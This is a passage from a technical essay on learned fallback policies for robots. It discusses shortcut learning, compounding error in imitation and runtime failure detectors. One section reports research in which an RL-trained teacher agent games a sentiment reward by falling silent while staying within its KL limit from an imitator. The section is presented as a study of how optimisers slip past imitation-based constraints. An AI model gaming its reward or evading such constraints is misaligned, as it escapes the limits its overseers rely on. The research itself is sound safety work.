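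Large modern robot models have the same weakness. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) attribute it to robot datasets combining many small collections, each with its own cameras and tasks. Suppose two collections share no viewpoints or tasks, and viewpoint and task vary independently within each. The statistical link between viewpoint and task across the combined data, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety within the collections in bits. If each collection has only one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the link is perfect, so an imitator can ignore its instructions and go by the camera angle. The link falls to a third when each collection has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, which raises C to 8.

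They tested this on a real arm running π0, a model pretrained on large robot datasets. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it tended to carry out the first, and its success rate on such swapped combinations was 0.2. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised the rate to 0.75. More variety doesn't always help. In a simulated test with a smaller model, success on new combinations fell to zero when they increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint.

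Other tests have found similar shortcuts. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), robot models nearly always went for the original object even after the researchers changed the instruction to name a different one. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf in one of two ways, depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations of one way had a white background, so the robot often used that way when it saw white, even when another book lay on top, and the upper book fell. The robot succeeded 44% of the time, and 84% after the researchers identified the misleading demonstrations and rebalanced the data.

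### The ideal Bayesian imitator

Better training might fix some of these faults, so we should also ask how well a perfect learner would do. A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the demonstrator, weighting each by its prior plausibility and its fit to the logs. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study an extreme version based on Solomonoff induction, whose hypotheses include every computable way of choosing actions. A hypothesis whose program is n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. No computer could run this imitator in full, but it is a standard ideal of careful and open-minded learning.

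Even this imitator must give some probability to actions the demonstrator would never take. The hypotheses "the driver is careful" and "the driver is careful until a corridor floods, then accelerates" fit logs without floods equally well, so those logs cannot change their relative weights. If the extra clause takes 10 bits to write, the second hypothesis keeps about a thousandth of the weight of the first, however many dry corridors the logs include.

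That small probability matters because developers often use imitators to constrain other agents. They train an agent by reinforcement learning (RL) to maximise a reward, but penalise or limit its departure from an imitator, hoping to keep its behaviour roughly human. They usually measure this departure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written KL(π‖ξ) for a policy π and an imitator ξ. It is the average amount of evidence an observer would get, from watching π act, that π rather than ξ was choosing the actions. It is measured in bits or nats, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

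Staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the human. If the driver would never enter floodwater but the imitator gives that action a 1% chance, an agent that copied the imitator exactly would have zero divergence from the imitator and infinite divergence from the driver.

### Little constraint in novel situations

Theorem 1 of the paper puts a limit on how much protection the KL divergence can offer after something new happens. Let U be the agent's utility function (what it is trying to maximise), E an event that has never happened before, and h the history up to the moment when E occurs. Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x. Then for any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

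**KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))] / log 2**

where d is a small constant and ξ(h) is the probability that the imitator's model gave to the history. In words, if the goal and the event are both easy to describe, some policy that pursues the goal almost perfectly is also close to the imitator. The bound does not depend on how the demonstrator behaved or on how long the policy goes on acting.

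The proof generalises the example of the driver who accelerates. Any hypothesis about the demonstrator can be altered by adding an instruction to its program: once E has occurred, find and follow a policy worth more than v. The added code is Δ bits long and consists of descriptions of E and U, the search's target v·ξ(h), and a few fixed lines. The altered hypothesis starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original, and keeps that ratio until E occurs because the two make identical predictions up to then. Since this holds for every hypothesis, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on hypotheses that predict π once E has occurred. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of π's actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π gives it, which limits the divergence to Δ bits. This bound is slightly tighter than the published formula.

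The amount of training data does not appear in the bound, even though more data would normally make an imitator more accurate. More data helps only because simple events occur in it, so the events that are still unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "the time is now T". However long the agent has been running, some later T has a very short description, such as a huge power of ten.

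An agent could imitate the human until such a moment, saving its whole KL allowance for it. But the wait might be astronomically long, because the result sets no upper bound on when the event will happen. The practical worry depends more on ordinary novelty, and Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite being trained on enormous datasets.

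Whether a near-optimal policy is harmful depends on the utility function, so the theorem doesn't imply that every such policy is. The paper argues separately that near-maximal reward is often a bad sign when the reward is only a proxy for what people want.

### A teacher that learns to stay silent

To test whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an openly available language model trained to predict text, as the imitator. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's lines. The agent's reward depended on how positive an automatic sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent could diverge from Mixtral's own version of the teacher by a total of 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

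The agents drifted towards saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, so the agents earned reward steadily when both sides stayed silent. Switching to silence used up much of the allowance in the first few replies, but staying silent used little more of it, because a model that has just seen several empty replies predicts more of them. The agents with 20 nats also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into each conversation.

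GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and rated the unmodified model better than the 10-nat agents in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agents in 88.7%. Doubling the conversation length while keeping the same limit on total divergence halved the divergence allowed per token, but empty replies did not become less common for the 10-nat agents and became more common for the 20-nat agents.

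An allowance of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the imitator would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had written "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents were within 10 nats of the imitator but further than that from the people it had learned from.

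The experiment supports the claim that an optimiser can easily steer an imitator into simple behaviour that its demonstrators would avoid, but it does not test the whole theory. Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator, and the result was rude rather than catastrophic. Silence is simple in itself, so the experiment also does not show whether being nearly optimal tends to make a policy simple, which the theorem relies on. It covers one task with a few training runs, and none involved a robot or a sudden change in the world.

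### Sampling and optimising

An agent that follows the unanimity rule uses its imitator differently from the silent teacher. When its world models disagree, it samples an action from the imitator without searching the imitator's predictions for actions that earn a high reward. Suppose a strange policy has a millionth of the weight in a Bayesian imitator. Sampling for a whole run is equivalent to drawing one hypothesis at random and following it, so the agent would follow this policy in about one run in a million, but an optimiser with an allowance of 14 nats could follow it every time.

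Theorem 1 is therefore not a direct argument against learned fallbacks, but it would be if engineers fine-tuned the fallback for reward and relied on a KL limit to keep its behavior humanlike. For that case, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree.

Sampling offers much less protection against a wrong hypothesis that is simple and plausible. Suppose two hypotheses fit the hospital's logs equally well: "the driver stops for obstacles" and "the driver stops for obstacles and for anything odd about the floor". If the second takes three more bits to write, the first has eight times its weight. If these are the only two hypotheses, an ideal Bayesian imitator would drive into the flood eight times out of nine.

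## What happens after the fallback takes control?

Once the robot's world models disagree, the fallback usually takes more than one action and may stay in control for many steps. Each action changes the state in which it must choose the next. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that a model's predictions don't affect its later inputs, which is true when sorting photographs but not when steering a robot.

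Suppose the hospital driver keeps to the middle of the corridor, and the imitator steers slightly too far left. The robot is now a little off centre, where the logs contain fewer examples, so the next command is more likely to be wrong too. A second error takes the robot closer to the wall, where examples are rarer still. The driver never scraped a wall, so if the robot does, the logs don't show how to get away from it. Covariate shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states met in use. Compounding error is the growth in mistakes when each one leads to less familiar states.

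*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a model that learned to steer in a racing video game from a person's recorded driving and left the track three or four times per lap. The usual explanations for poor performance did not apply. The model predicted the person's steering almost as well on new recordings as on its training recordings, a model of that type was capable of the task, and more recordings did not fix the problem.

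### The cost of a mistake over a long run

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the possible cost of such errors grows with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, each costing between 0 and 1, and the imitator chooses wrongly with probability ε in states drawn from the demonstrator's own runs. Then:

**Extra cost ≤ T²ε**

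The proof splits each run at the imitator's first mistake. Before that mistake, the imitator has done what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in the demonstrator's states and its average error rate is still ε. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After a mistake, in the worst case, every remaining step adds a loss of 1. There are at most T of these steps, so the extra loss is at most T × Tε.

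If T is 100 steps and ε is 0.001, the chance of a mistake is at most 10% and the bound on the average loss is 10 steps. A robot that never recovers from a mistake actually loses 4.9 steps per run on average, because some mistakes come late. About 90% of runs contain no mistake, and the others lose about half their steps. Doubling the length of the task to 200 steps raises the average loss to 18.8 steps, nearly four times as much.

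Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that some problems really do produce this quadratic growth. They also prove a much better bound for tasks where recovery is possible:

**Extra cost ≤ uTε**

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If correcting the error would add one step's cost, u is 1 and the bound is 0.1 instead of 10. If it would add five steps' cost, the bound is 0.5. If the robot has fallen down the stairs, u may be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε.

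To see why this works, imagine a series of runs in which the imitator drives for the first t steps and the driver handles the rest. The driver controls the whole run when t is 0, and the imitator does when t is T. Increasing t by one changes who chooses a single action. This makes no difference if the two would choose the same action, and otherwise makes the outcome worse by at most u. Adding up T such changes gives a bound of uTε.

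However, ε in T²ε is the imitator's error rate in the demonstrator's states, which behaviour cloning is meant to minimise, while ε in uTε is its error rate in the states it reaches itself. Steering away from a wall might be easy for a driver, which makes u small, but an imitator that has never seen it done gets it wrong most of the time. A forgiving task therefore does not bring a clone's cost down to 0.1 unless the clone has also learned to recover. DAgger is meant to reduce this second error rate by having the demonstrator label the states that the imitator reaches.

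### Starting in the wrong place

Both bounds also assume that the imitator starts where the demonstrator would have started. A fallback starts wherever the robot is when the models disagree, which might be in a flooded corridor or in a position the planner chose, such as halfway past a parked trolley with 30 centimetres to spare. The driver always waited behind trolleys, so the logs contain no examples of being beside one. The models may all have rated the overtaking plan as safe, but they evaluated it as if the planner would finish it. They did not evaluate what the imitator would do if it took over partway through.

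A low ε gives little reassurance about such states because it is an average. The hospital's logs contain 429 visits to the corridor, ramp and loading dock, but only 4 are to the dock. An imitator could make a mistake on every dock visit and still have an overall error rate below 1%. The logs contain no visits to the flooded corridor, so the imitator's behaviour there has no effect on ε.

Suppose ε is still 0.001 in familiar states, but the imitator has a 50% chance of error in unfamiliar ones. The table gives the average number of steps lost out of 100. In the middle column, the robot never recovers from its first mistake. In the right-hand column, the robot loses only one step for each mistake.

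| Where the imitator starts | No recovery | Immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Where the driver would have been | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| In an unfamiliar state that lasts one step | 52.4 | 0.6 |
| In an unfamiliar area that takes 20 steps to cross | 99.0 | 10.1 |

If the robot doesn't recover, a single unfamiliar step at the handover raises its loss from 4.9 to 52.4, far above the theorem's bound of 10. The bound doesn't apply here because the theorem's assumption about the starting state no longer holds. In the 20-step area, even a robot that recovers immediately has about 100 times the loss of one that starts in a familiar state.

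Some handovers are less serious than this. If the models' predictions differ only for an untried action, such as reversing in the main corridor, the imitator starts roughly where the driver would have been, so the ordinary bounds are a reasonable guide.

### Drift and external novelty

The robot can therefore end up in an unfamiliar state because the imitator drifted there or because the world changed. Preventing drift would not help with the second cause. An imitator that matched the driver perfectly in every state of the ordinary, dry hospital would never drift, because it would never make the first mistake. But its behaviour in a flood would be no better determined than before.

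Drift also takes time, so an imitator that starts in a familiar state has a low error rate at first, which rises as the robot strays. With external novelty, meaning unfamiliarity caused by a change in the world, the error rate is high from the first step. Engineers can reduce drift by giving the imitator control for shorter periods or by recording the driver steering back from awkward positions, but neither measure teaches the imitator to handle external novelty such as water.

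The planner can also leave the robot in an unfamiliar position. The fallback then faces an unfamiliar state from the moment of the handover, as it would in a flood, but the hospital itself hasn't changed. Engineers could recreate such a state by, for example, parking the robot beside a trolley, and then record what a human driver does next. But they would have to guess which positions the planner is likely to leave the robot in, and a new planner might leave it in others.

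The two problems can also occur together. A flood may cause the first wrong turn, which takes the robot into a storeroom that the driver never entered. The storeroom is dry and was there all along, but the imitator has no examples of how to get out.

### Long tasks need not be harder

Newer theory is more favourable to behaviour cloning in its ordinary use. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) discusses a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra, who found that task length may not worsen the imitator's performance if engineers train it with log-loss. Log-loss, also called cross-entropy, penalises an imitator for giving a low probability to an action the demonstrator took.

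A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose the demonstrator always acts the same way in a given state, and the learner has a finite list Π of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's. Each candidate is a single rule that applies at every step. Log-loss gives an infinite penalty to any candidate that rules out a recorded action, so only candidates that match all the logs survive. If a candidate departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a proportion δ of runs, its chance of surviving N recorded runs is (1 − δ)ᴺ. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − γ, every survivor satisfies:

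**δ ≤ ln(|Π|/γ) / N**

With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 runs and a γ of 5%, δ is at most about 1%. The formula does not include the number of steps, T. If a failed delivery adds the same loss however long it takes, an imitator that fails in at most 1% of runs is equally good for tasks of 100 steps and tasks of 10,000. If every step can add 1 to the loss, the loss grows in proportion to T, not T².

This is consistent with the older bound, which treats ε as fixed while the task gets longer. A longer run also contains more examples. If the imitator departs from the demonstrator in 1% of runs, and makes one mistake in each of those when tested on the demonstrator's states, then ε is 0.01/T and T²ε is only 0.01T.

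The result does not help with handovers, because all N runs start where the driver started. As with the ideal Bayesian imitator, no number of runs on dry roads can rule out a candidate that accelerates in floods.

### When small errors grow

Counting mistakes makes sense for an imitator that chooses between "left", "right" and "stop". An imitator that outputs a steering angle will almost never match the driver's angle exactly, even if it is always close. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner's typical error can shrink in proportion to the number of examples while its chance of an exact match stays at zero. In that case ε is 1 and the bound of T²ε becomes T², which is useless because the total loss over T steps can't exceed T.

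How well the fallback performs depends on whether small errors fade or grow. Control engineers call a system exponentially stable if the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially, as they do when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially even if the system is stable both when left alone and when the demonstrator controls it. Their result covers a common class of imitators, whose average command is a smooth function of the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. For some problems, the error in use over T steps is at least of order 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable error on the demonstrator's states, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 130. If the system can be unstable when left alone, the factor can be 2ᵀ for every kind of imitator, or about 1,000 over ten steps.

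The proof uses two possible worlds that fit the logs equally well. Once the robot has strayed slightly to one side, each step multiplies its sideways error by a number that depends on the world and on a, the strength of the imitator's correction. In one version of the example, the multiplier is 1.2 + a in the first world and −0.95 + a in the second. A negative multiplier means that the robot swings across to the other side.

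Setting a to −1.2 removes the error in one step in the first world but more than doubles it on every step in the second. The numbers that multiply the error at each step in the two worlds always differ by 2.15, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1, and the error must grow in at least one world. The best compromise is −0.125, which makes the error grow by 7.5% per step in both. The logs don't help in choosing a, because the demonstrator never strayed sideways and so never had to correct.

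Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds. But the imitator also has to match the demonstrator's response to errors in another direction, and in the first world, matching that response cancels the effect that made inaction safe. In simulations of a system built on this principle, sending random commands or none at all caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and both eventually outperformed every learned policy. During training, the clone's predictions on unseen demonstrations improved while its performance when controlling the system got worse.

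The proof depends on the learner not knowing how the world works. A learner that knew which world it was in could restrict itself to imitators that are stable there. A learned fallback can easily lack this knowledge too, because it takes control when the agent's world models disagree. Two models that disagree about how slippery a floor is may still imply the same correction, so not every disagreement is so harmful. But the agent may well be unsure which correction is right when the imitator has to make one.

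Better data can prevent the exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that errors in behaviour cloning compound only to a limited extent if the demonstrator can recover from disturbances and the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses a practical way to spread them. Engineers add random noise to the demonstrator's commands during some of the recordings, so the logs record how the demonstrator gets back on course. Under the theory, the noise does not have to push the system in every possible direction, because it supplies examples in the directions where errors would otherwise grow.

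These guarantees are about drift from familiar starting states. Zhang and colleagues measure an imitator's error by starting it and the demonstrator in the same state, drawn from the same distribution as the training runs. Adding steering noise to demonstrations in a dry corridor might teach the imitator to recover from a skid, but those demonstrations still wouldn't show it how to drive through a flood.

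### Acting without looking

Zhang and colleagues also study action chunking, in which an imitator predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several of them before checking its sensors again. Checking less often can help because an imitator that reacts to its own errors may make them worse. If the system is stable when left alone, the errors fade while the imitator isn't reacting to them, and Zhang and colleagues prove that long enough sequences keep the errors from growing exponentially.

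This is a common explanation for the success of action chunking in robotics, but it may not be the main one. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained simulated robots on four tasks, including screwing a leg onto a table and fitting a gear. The robots could see only the two most recent camera frames. Each robot predicted 15 actions at a time, and the researchers varied how many it carried out before looking again. When the robots learned from human demonstrators, an intermediate number of actions worked best on all four tasks. When they learned from automated demonstrators that used only information available to the robot, looking again after every action worked best.

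Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to human memory. Someone who pauses before inserting a table leg knows how long they have paused, but a robot with two frames of memory has no record of this, so it may copy the pause again and again. Carrying out a longer sequence of actions gets it past the pause. When the researchers added pauses, hidden plans and repeated adjustments to the automated demonstrator for the table task, longer sequences worked better again.

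They then tried to reduce compounding error directly on the table task. With only 100 demonstrations, even the copy of the automated demonstrator did best when it carried out four actions at a time, which suggests that compounding error was a real problem. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 only slightly favoured shorter sequences. Three rounds of corrections also slightly favoured shorter sequences for the copy of the automated demonstrator, but made no noticeable difference for the copy of the demonstrator with hidden memory.

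Zhang and colleagues found that longer sequences still helped on a different task, hanging up a tool, even though the robot could see everything its demonstrator used. Zeng and colleagues suggest that longer sequences helped because the dataset was small, or because the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time. Discarding its failed attempts could have made the remaining ones depend on hidden information.

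The two studies are easier to reconcile if compounding error matters mainly where data are scarce. A learned fallback would still be vulnerable in that case, because it may have thousands of demonstrations in total but very few near the state where it takes control. Its situation there is probably closer to the test with 100 demonstrations than to the one with 1,000. Long action sequences are also a risky remedy when conditions can change, because a robot that commits to eight actions will not respond to deeper water until it finishes them.

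Zeng and colleagues recommend giving robots more memory instead. On a real task, tipping a single pill out of a bottle, a robot with two frames of memory succeeded in 75% of trials at its best sequence length. A robot with eight frames succeeded in 90% while looking again after every two actions. Each robot had only 20 trials, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

But more memory could make handovers harder. Just after a handover, the imitator's memory contains frames from the planner's driving. Even if the robot is now in an ordinary part of the corridor, the driver may never have arrived there at that speed or from that direction. Zeng and colleagues note that a longer memory increases the risk of unfamiliar inputs and needs more data to compensate. An imitator that sees only the present has no record of how the robot got there, which might be an advantage here.

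### When control goes back and forth

The agent can apply the unanimity rule again after every step and return control to the planner once a plan passes, so the imitator need not keep control until the end of the task. Bagnell points out that T in the T²ε bound can stand for how long the effects of one mistake last, instead of the number of steps in the task. If the imitator has control for 10 steps at a time and the planner can undo any damage, T is 10 for each spell. With ε = 0.001, the bound for ten spells that all start in familiar states is 10 × 10² × 0.001 = 1, compared with 10 for a single spell of 100 steps.

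Frequent handovers help less if they happen in unfamiliar states. Suppose again that the imitator has a 50% chance of error on its first step and can't recover by itself. One spell of 10 steps loses about 5 steps on average, compared with 52.4 if the imitator drives for all 100. But ten such spells lose about 50, because the robot runs the same risk at each handover, so returning control early helps only if the planner then keeps it.

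The planner may also regain control late when an early return would be most useful. If the world models and the imitator learned from the same logs, a mistake that takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar is likely to keep the models disagreeing, so the imitator stays in control. The models tend to agree, and the planner to take over, once the imitator has returned to a familiar corridor, where it would probably have managed well anyway.

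Even returning control to the planner promptly can cause problems. Suppose the planner looks only a few metres ahead and approves a route towards the flooded corridor while the robot is still on dry floor. At the water's edge the models disagree, so the imitator takes over and backs away, as the driver did from large obstacles. Two metres back, the models agree again and the planner sends the robot forward. The robot can repeat this loop without ever delivering the medicine, even though neither part of the agent has made an obvious mistake.

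Zeng and colleagues saw similar loops within single policies. Robots with short memories lined up a table leg over and over without inserting it, and in a simulated kitchen a robot kept switching between two nearby tasks without finishing either. Each movement was a reasonable copy of something in the demonstrations. Three rounds of corrections did not remove the loops when the demonstrator relied on hidden memory, because the corrections relied on it too.

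Engineers could break the cycle at the water's edge by making the imitator keep control for a minimum time after each handover. It would have longer to get clear of the flood, but its errors would also have longer to compound. Or the agent could record where each handover happened and penalize returning there. The planner might then choose the lift while the robot is still on dry floor, provided that the models all predict from there that the detour is better than the default.

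## Does disagreement between models predict the imitator's failures?

If gaps in the logs cause both the world models' disagreement and the imitator's failures, the imitator should fail more often in states where the world models disagree. A direct test would measure disagreement and failure in the same states, but most experiments measure only one and use a proxy for the other. The oldest of these experiments had imitators drive a simulated car and measured how much they disagreed with each other.

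### Imitators at a roundabout

In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) introduced CARNOVEL, a benchmark built on the driving simulator CARLA. They trained imitators on recordings of CARLA's rule-based autopilot in one town, then tested them on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns that weren't in the recordings. Two earlier imitators, which had completed almost every route in a second town after training in the first, completed 8% and 20% of the roundabout routes.

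Filos and colleagues proposed robust imitative planning (RIP), which trains several imitators on resampled copies of the same recordings. Each imitator gives a proposed route a log-likelihood, which is higher for routes the autopilot would more plausibly have driven. Suppose three imitators score two routes at a roundabout as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Route | Imitator 1 | Imitator 2 | Imitator 3 |
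|---|---|---|---|
| Across the island | −1 | −9 | −12 |
| Around the island | −4 | −5 | −3 |

A car that relied on imitator 1 alone would drive across the island, and the route's score of −1 would not look wrong. This is a general problem with using one model's likelihood as an alarm, because the planner picks the route the model rates highest and so tends to find bad routes that the model overrates. The variance across imitators is much more informative here, at about 22 for the route across the island and 0.7 for the route around it. The worst-case version of RIP compares each route's lowest score, −12 against −5, and drives around.

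The success rates suggest that the way the planner combines the scores matters more than having several imitators.

| Method | Odd turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single imitative model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20% |
| Ensemble, best score counts | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average score counts | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score counts | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42% |

The planners in the three lower rows all use ensembles, but the one that relied on the most favourable imitator did worse in roundabouts than the single model. Even the worst-case planner failed there more often than it succeeded.

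Filos and colleagues defined a detection score to measure how well a model's uncertainty predicts its infractions (accidents and traffic violations). The score is the correlation between the two over four-second windows. They also collected 50 scenes per method that ended in a crash and checked the uncertainty four seconds before each crash. At that point, the ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the single model's likelihood was not.

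A variant called AdaRIP hands control to an expert when the variance passes a threshold, then updates the imitators on what the expert did. With the autopilot as the expert, success rates on the hardest tasks rose as these demonstrations accumulated. DAgger can similarly use uncertainty to decide when an expert should take over. Filos and colleagues caution that AdaRIP uses data inefficiently and is prone to forgetting what it learned earlier.

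Every member of this ensemble was an imitator, so CARNOVEL shows that gaps in the demonstrations can make imitators disagree, and that they tend to crash where they disagree. It did not test world models, which might not disagree in the same places. A car's tyres and steering work on a flat roundabout much as they do on any other bend, so world models could agree about where the car would go even where the imitators disagreed about which way to steer. A slope, however, changes how the car responds to the throttle, and world models trained on flat roads would probably disagree about that. The case that world models and imitators share a weakness is therefore stronger on hills than in roundabouts, where the imitators did worst.

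### Alarms for robot imitators

Later work has moved from simulated cars to robot arms, and most of it sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction, which needs only successful runs. Engineers might record the highest alarm score in each of 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the largest of these scores. A new successful run then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of setting off the alarm, because each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score. This limits false alarms but not missed failures, and the limit holds only if the new run takes place in the same conditions as the old ones.

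*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) applied this approach to imitation policies. Its score, logpZO, measures how unusual the imitator's observations are and has become a standard baseline.

Unusual observations are a rather poor sign of failure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combined an observation score with a measure of how scattered the imitator's sampled actions were. Across five tasks, an alarm that required both scores to be high caught 91% of failures and cleared 65% of successes. An alarm that required only one high score caught every failure but cleared just 5% of successes. These figures may somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers chose the threshold type and time window that worked best across the same five tasks.

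They also sorted the runs by whether they had altered the scene. On average, both scores were higher in failed runs with familiar scenes than in successful runs with altered ones. An imitator can fail in familiar scenes and succeed in altered ones. This weakens the link between disagreement and failure, since a change that makes world models disagree may not affect the imitator. On Push-T, the block-pushing task, the observation score alone had a balanced accuracy of only 0.55, while the action score alone reached 0.71. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

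The assumption that conditions stay unchanged also causes problems. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE, a detector that reads an imitator's internal state with a small trained network. They calibrated it on familiar scenes and then gave the robot new objects, clutter and different lighting. They report F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over nine alarm settings. For one real robot policy, SAFE scored 0.41. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to its training and calibration raised this to 0.54, but predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73, because most runs failed. For a second policy, SAFE scored 0.75 without these additions and 0.81 with them, while predicting failure every time would have scored 0.77.

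An agent that set its disagreement threshold from runs in dry corridors would have the same problem, since the threshold would be least trustworthy in a flood.

### World models as monitors

Detectors built on a learned world model come closest to testing whether disagreement between models predicts the imitator's failures. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, trained a single world model on successful runs only. It predicts a range of possible next states, and the width of that range is the alarm score. On a two-armed robot that plugs in data-centre cables, the score flagged 95.1% of failures and correctly passed 87.9% of normal runs.

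That result is impressive, but the test set had only nine failures and seven normal runs. It also did not test an imitator, because a technician was steering the robot from over 7,000 miles away. Its best evidence for the visit-count argument may be a false alarm. Uncertainty rose when the operator tried to grab a cable and then abandoned the attempt. These attempts were not failures, but attempts like them made up a small part of the training data.

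Ward and colleagues also tested an imitator, a diffusion policy doing Push-T. They forced it to fail by recolouring the block or reducing its friction, and the world model's uncertainty was generally higher than in normal runs. But the world model had not been trained on orange blocks, so the colour alone might have raised its uncertainty, whether or not the imitator was about to fail.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, studied a setup much closer to the one that matters here. For each of four surgical tasks, such as picking up a needle, they trained an imitator and a world model on the same human demonstrations. They then scored 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones, all with the imitator in control. Their main score measures surprise, meaning how improbable the next observed image is under the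 world model, given the recent images and the robot's commands.

The table compares it with other scores on the same runs. The first four scores use the camera on the robot's wrist. The last column covers 20 failures in which the researchers placed the needle somewhere unfamiliar at the start.

| Alarm score | Failures caught | False alarms | Unfamiliar starts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's surprise at what happened | 95.6% | 2.5% | 20 of 20 |
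| World model's prediction error | 19.7% | 7.5% | 6 of 20 |
| Spread of the world model's predictions | 4.1% | 0% | 6 of 20 |
| Unusual observations (logpZO) | 61.9% | 2.5% | 20 of 20 |
| Disagreement among three imitators | 32.2% | 2.5% | 2 of 20 |

The top row shows that a world model can recognise an imitator's failures very well, but surprise can be measured only after the robot has acted. On average, the alarm came about a second after the failure began, and 3.4 seconds after it for the unfamiliar starts. The agent has to apply the unanimity rule before it acts, when it has only predictions to compare.

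The spread of predictions is available in advance, but it was nearly useless for detecting failures. Even when Huang and colleagues chose the threshold afterwards to allow 5% false alarms on each task, it caught only 6.9% of failures. This counts against a link between disagreement and failure but doesn't directly refute it, because the spread came from sampling one world model 16 times. A single model's samples reflect how variable the world is according to that model, while ensemble disagreement reflects how far the data leave the answer open. One model's samples can be nearly identical even when a separately trained model would predict something different.

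Many of the failures also had little to do with ignorance, because the researchers caused 230 of the 320, for example by opening the gripper, freezing the camera or making the needle slip. There is no reason for a world model's uncertainty to rise before an experimenter introduces a fault. When added up, the published counts show that disagreement among the three imitators caught 48 of the imitator's own 90 failures (53%) but only 55 of the 230 induced ones (24%). The world model's spread caught 3 of the 90.

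The camera also mattered a great deal. With a fixed camera, the surprise score detected 46.2% of failures and only 3 of the 20 unfamiliar starts.

*MAIA* (Qiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that does give advance warning. Its world model predicts what the cameras and a force sensor will register over the next 50 control steps if the robot carries out its planned actions. A second network, trained on labelled examples of trouble such as jamming and lost contact, estimates from these predictions whether something will go wrong. The detector's balanced accuracy was 0.765 on the 13 kinds of task it had trained on. On five new tasks it was 0.615 with no further training and 0.710 after ten example runs of each. SAFE's balanced accuracy fell from 0.724 to 0.495 on the new tasks, which is no better than guessing. SAFE had no example runs to adapt to, so the fair comparison is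 with 0.615.

The detector gave sustained warning of 46% of the problems on familiar tasks and 41% on new ones, typically a little under a second ahead. This was still enough to improve performance. When an imitator proposed eight action sequences at a time and the robot carried out the one with the lowest predicted risk, success rose from 52.6% to 61.5% over 540 trials per method. An agent could screen a learned fallback's proposals in the same way if it had examples of problems to learn from.

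*Foresight* (2026), a similar detector, takes its inputs from a world model but learns only from whether each run succeeded. Both detectors learn what failure looks like, so neither tests whether a world model's uncertainty alone predicts failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) is closer to the unanimity rule in that respect, because it adds an ensemble of predictors to a world model and sets a conformal threshold for unfamiliar states. It aims to keep a robot out of states that the world model cannot predict, which may not be the states where an imitator errs.

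### Agreement off the track

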